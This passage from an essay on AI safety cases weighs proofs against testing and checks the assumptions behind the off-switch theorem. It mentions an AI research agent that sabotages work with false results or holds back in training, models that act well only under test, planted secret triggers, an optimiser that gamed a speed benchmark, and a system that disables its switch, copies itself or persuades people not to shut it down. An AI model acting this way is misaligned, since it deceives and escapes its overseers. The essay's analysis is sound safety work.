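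When a game-playing program diverges, it wastes only a training run. Risking the rejection of a good method makes more sense the more harmful and harder to reverse a failure would be. Failing to find a counterexample also doesn't prove that a method is safe. In Witsenhausen's problem, Lu and Li's numerical searches missed most of the rules that outperform linear ones.

### A theorem as one piece of evidence

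A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions. It should also list defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if they were justified. Some would show that a claim is false, and others only that the evidence does not support it, a distinction similar to Lakatos's between global and local counterexamples.

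*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence, alongside others such as expert judgement. It evaluates that evidence by whether the proof is sound, the tools are reliable, and the verified model matches the system the developer built.

The debate safety case that Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched in 2025 shows how small a theorem's part can be. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims, and each has at least one obvious defeater:

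- The agent has become good at debate. This fails if it deliberately held back during training.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest. This fails if dishonest arguments can win, for example because the judges make consistent mistakes.
- It will stay honest in use. This fails if its work differs too much from its training and further training does not correct the change.
- The company can tolerate occasional errors. This fails if a single false result could do serious harm.

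The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. The other three need experiments or facts about how the company uses the agent.

Assumptions deserve so much attention because becoming surer of them can lower the overall limit on risk far more than strengthening the proof. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million, provided that its assumptions hold, and the developer is 95 per cent sure that they do. If they don't hold, the proof gives no limit, so the developer can say only that the overall chance is at most about 5 per cent. A proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change this figure, but becoming 99 per cent sure of the assumptions would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

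A safety case can fail in the same way as the proofs it cites, because people can list an assumption without checking it. Researchers tested TDC on Baird's example even though it does not meet the convergence theorem's stated conditions. A list of assumptions also would not have exposed the false theorem about CVaR.

Outside review can help with both problems, particularly if the developer who writes the safety case also wants to release the system. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report to the UK House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps, including independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release.

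### Relying on tests

Developers could also put most of their effort into testing the real system. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* comes closest to this view, although it supports a mixture of methods and does not reject proofs. The speaker's library, Hypothesis, lets a programmer write a property, such as "sorting a list never changes its length", and then searches for inputs that violate it. The search runs the actual program, so there is no separate model that might be wrong.

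On this view, theory is most useful for showing what to test. Doyle's counterexample gave engineers a reason to measure the stability margins of every LQG design. Rohrs's plant showed that they should monitor an adaptive controller's gains as well as its output. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors led Kwa and colleagues to examine the extreme scores of real reward models. Ordinary testing could easily have left out each of these measurements.

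The usual objection to relying on tests is that they miss rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Even that overstates what the test shows, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It takes about three million trouble-free miles to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below that limit, and about three billion if the limit is one failure in a billion miles.

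These figures also assume that conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to sharing the road with them. A language model might behave well only when it recognises a test, or someone might have planted a harmful response to a secret phrase that testers have no practical way to find. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

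A system that optimises its test results can also score well without doing the task being tested. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes an optimiser tasked with speeding up a data store. The benchmark generated its values from a random seed, so the optimiser saved only the seed and recreated the values when it needed them. It reported about six times the original speed.

Some researchers hope to estimate how often rare failures would happen without waiting for them to occur. ARC now plans to use a model's structure to calculate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Its researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network, often far more efficiently than sampling does, but this is still far from predicting what an AI agent will do in the world.

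Supporters of testing can answer that proofs have a similar weakness. A developer can expand a world model that leaves something out, but the expanded model may also be incomplete. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* concludes that both testing and formal modelling can narrow the gap between model and world, but neither can certify that the gap has closed. The world also changes, so a model that is good enough now may become inadequate.

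### Checking the assumptions of the off-switch result

The off-switch theorem shows that a robot unsure whether an action would help or harm does at least as well by letting a human decide. A developer might cite it in a safety case as a reason to expect a system to accept being shut down. The table lists the main assumptions.

| Assumption | How to check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
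| The human makes the right decision | Compare people's past decisions with the outcomes, especially when the stakes were high | The robot may act without asking, and the surer it is that the action is good, the fewer errors it tolerates |
| The robot's beliefs allow for the true value of the action | Give it harmful proposals that its designers know to be harmful, and see whether it considers that possibility | It can become certain that a harmful action is good, and then it has no reason to wait |
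| The human knows everything relevant that the robot knows | Show people the robot's information and see whether their decisions change | The robot may do better by bypassing the human, even if they share the same goal |
| Asking has no cost | Measure delays and any loss of reward when the system asks | The robot acts at once if asking costs more than it expects to gain from the human's decision |
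| The robot can learn the action's value only from the human | Look for other sources it could consult | It may disable the switch, find out the value for itself and then decide |
| The robot maximises its estimate of what the human wants | There is no established test; shutdown trials give only indirect evidence | The theorem does not apply |

The last assumption, that the system maximises an estimate of what people want, is the hardest to defend for a language model. Developers train these models to produce answers that score well, which does not establish that the models maximise such an estimate. A model that accepts shutdown in a thousand trials may do so for some other reason, which might not hold in a new situation. Until someone can check the assumption, the theorem is weak evidence that a deployed model will accept being switched off, though it still identifies things worth measuring,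 such as human error and the burden of asking people.

Ryan Carey instead proposed making obedience depend on a small, verified component. A proof that a switch cuts the power would need no assumptions about the model's beliefs or goals, but it would still have to assume, for instance, that the model cannot tamper with the switch, copy itself to another computer or persuade people not to press it. Engineers can test at least the first two assumptions by attacking the system.
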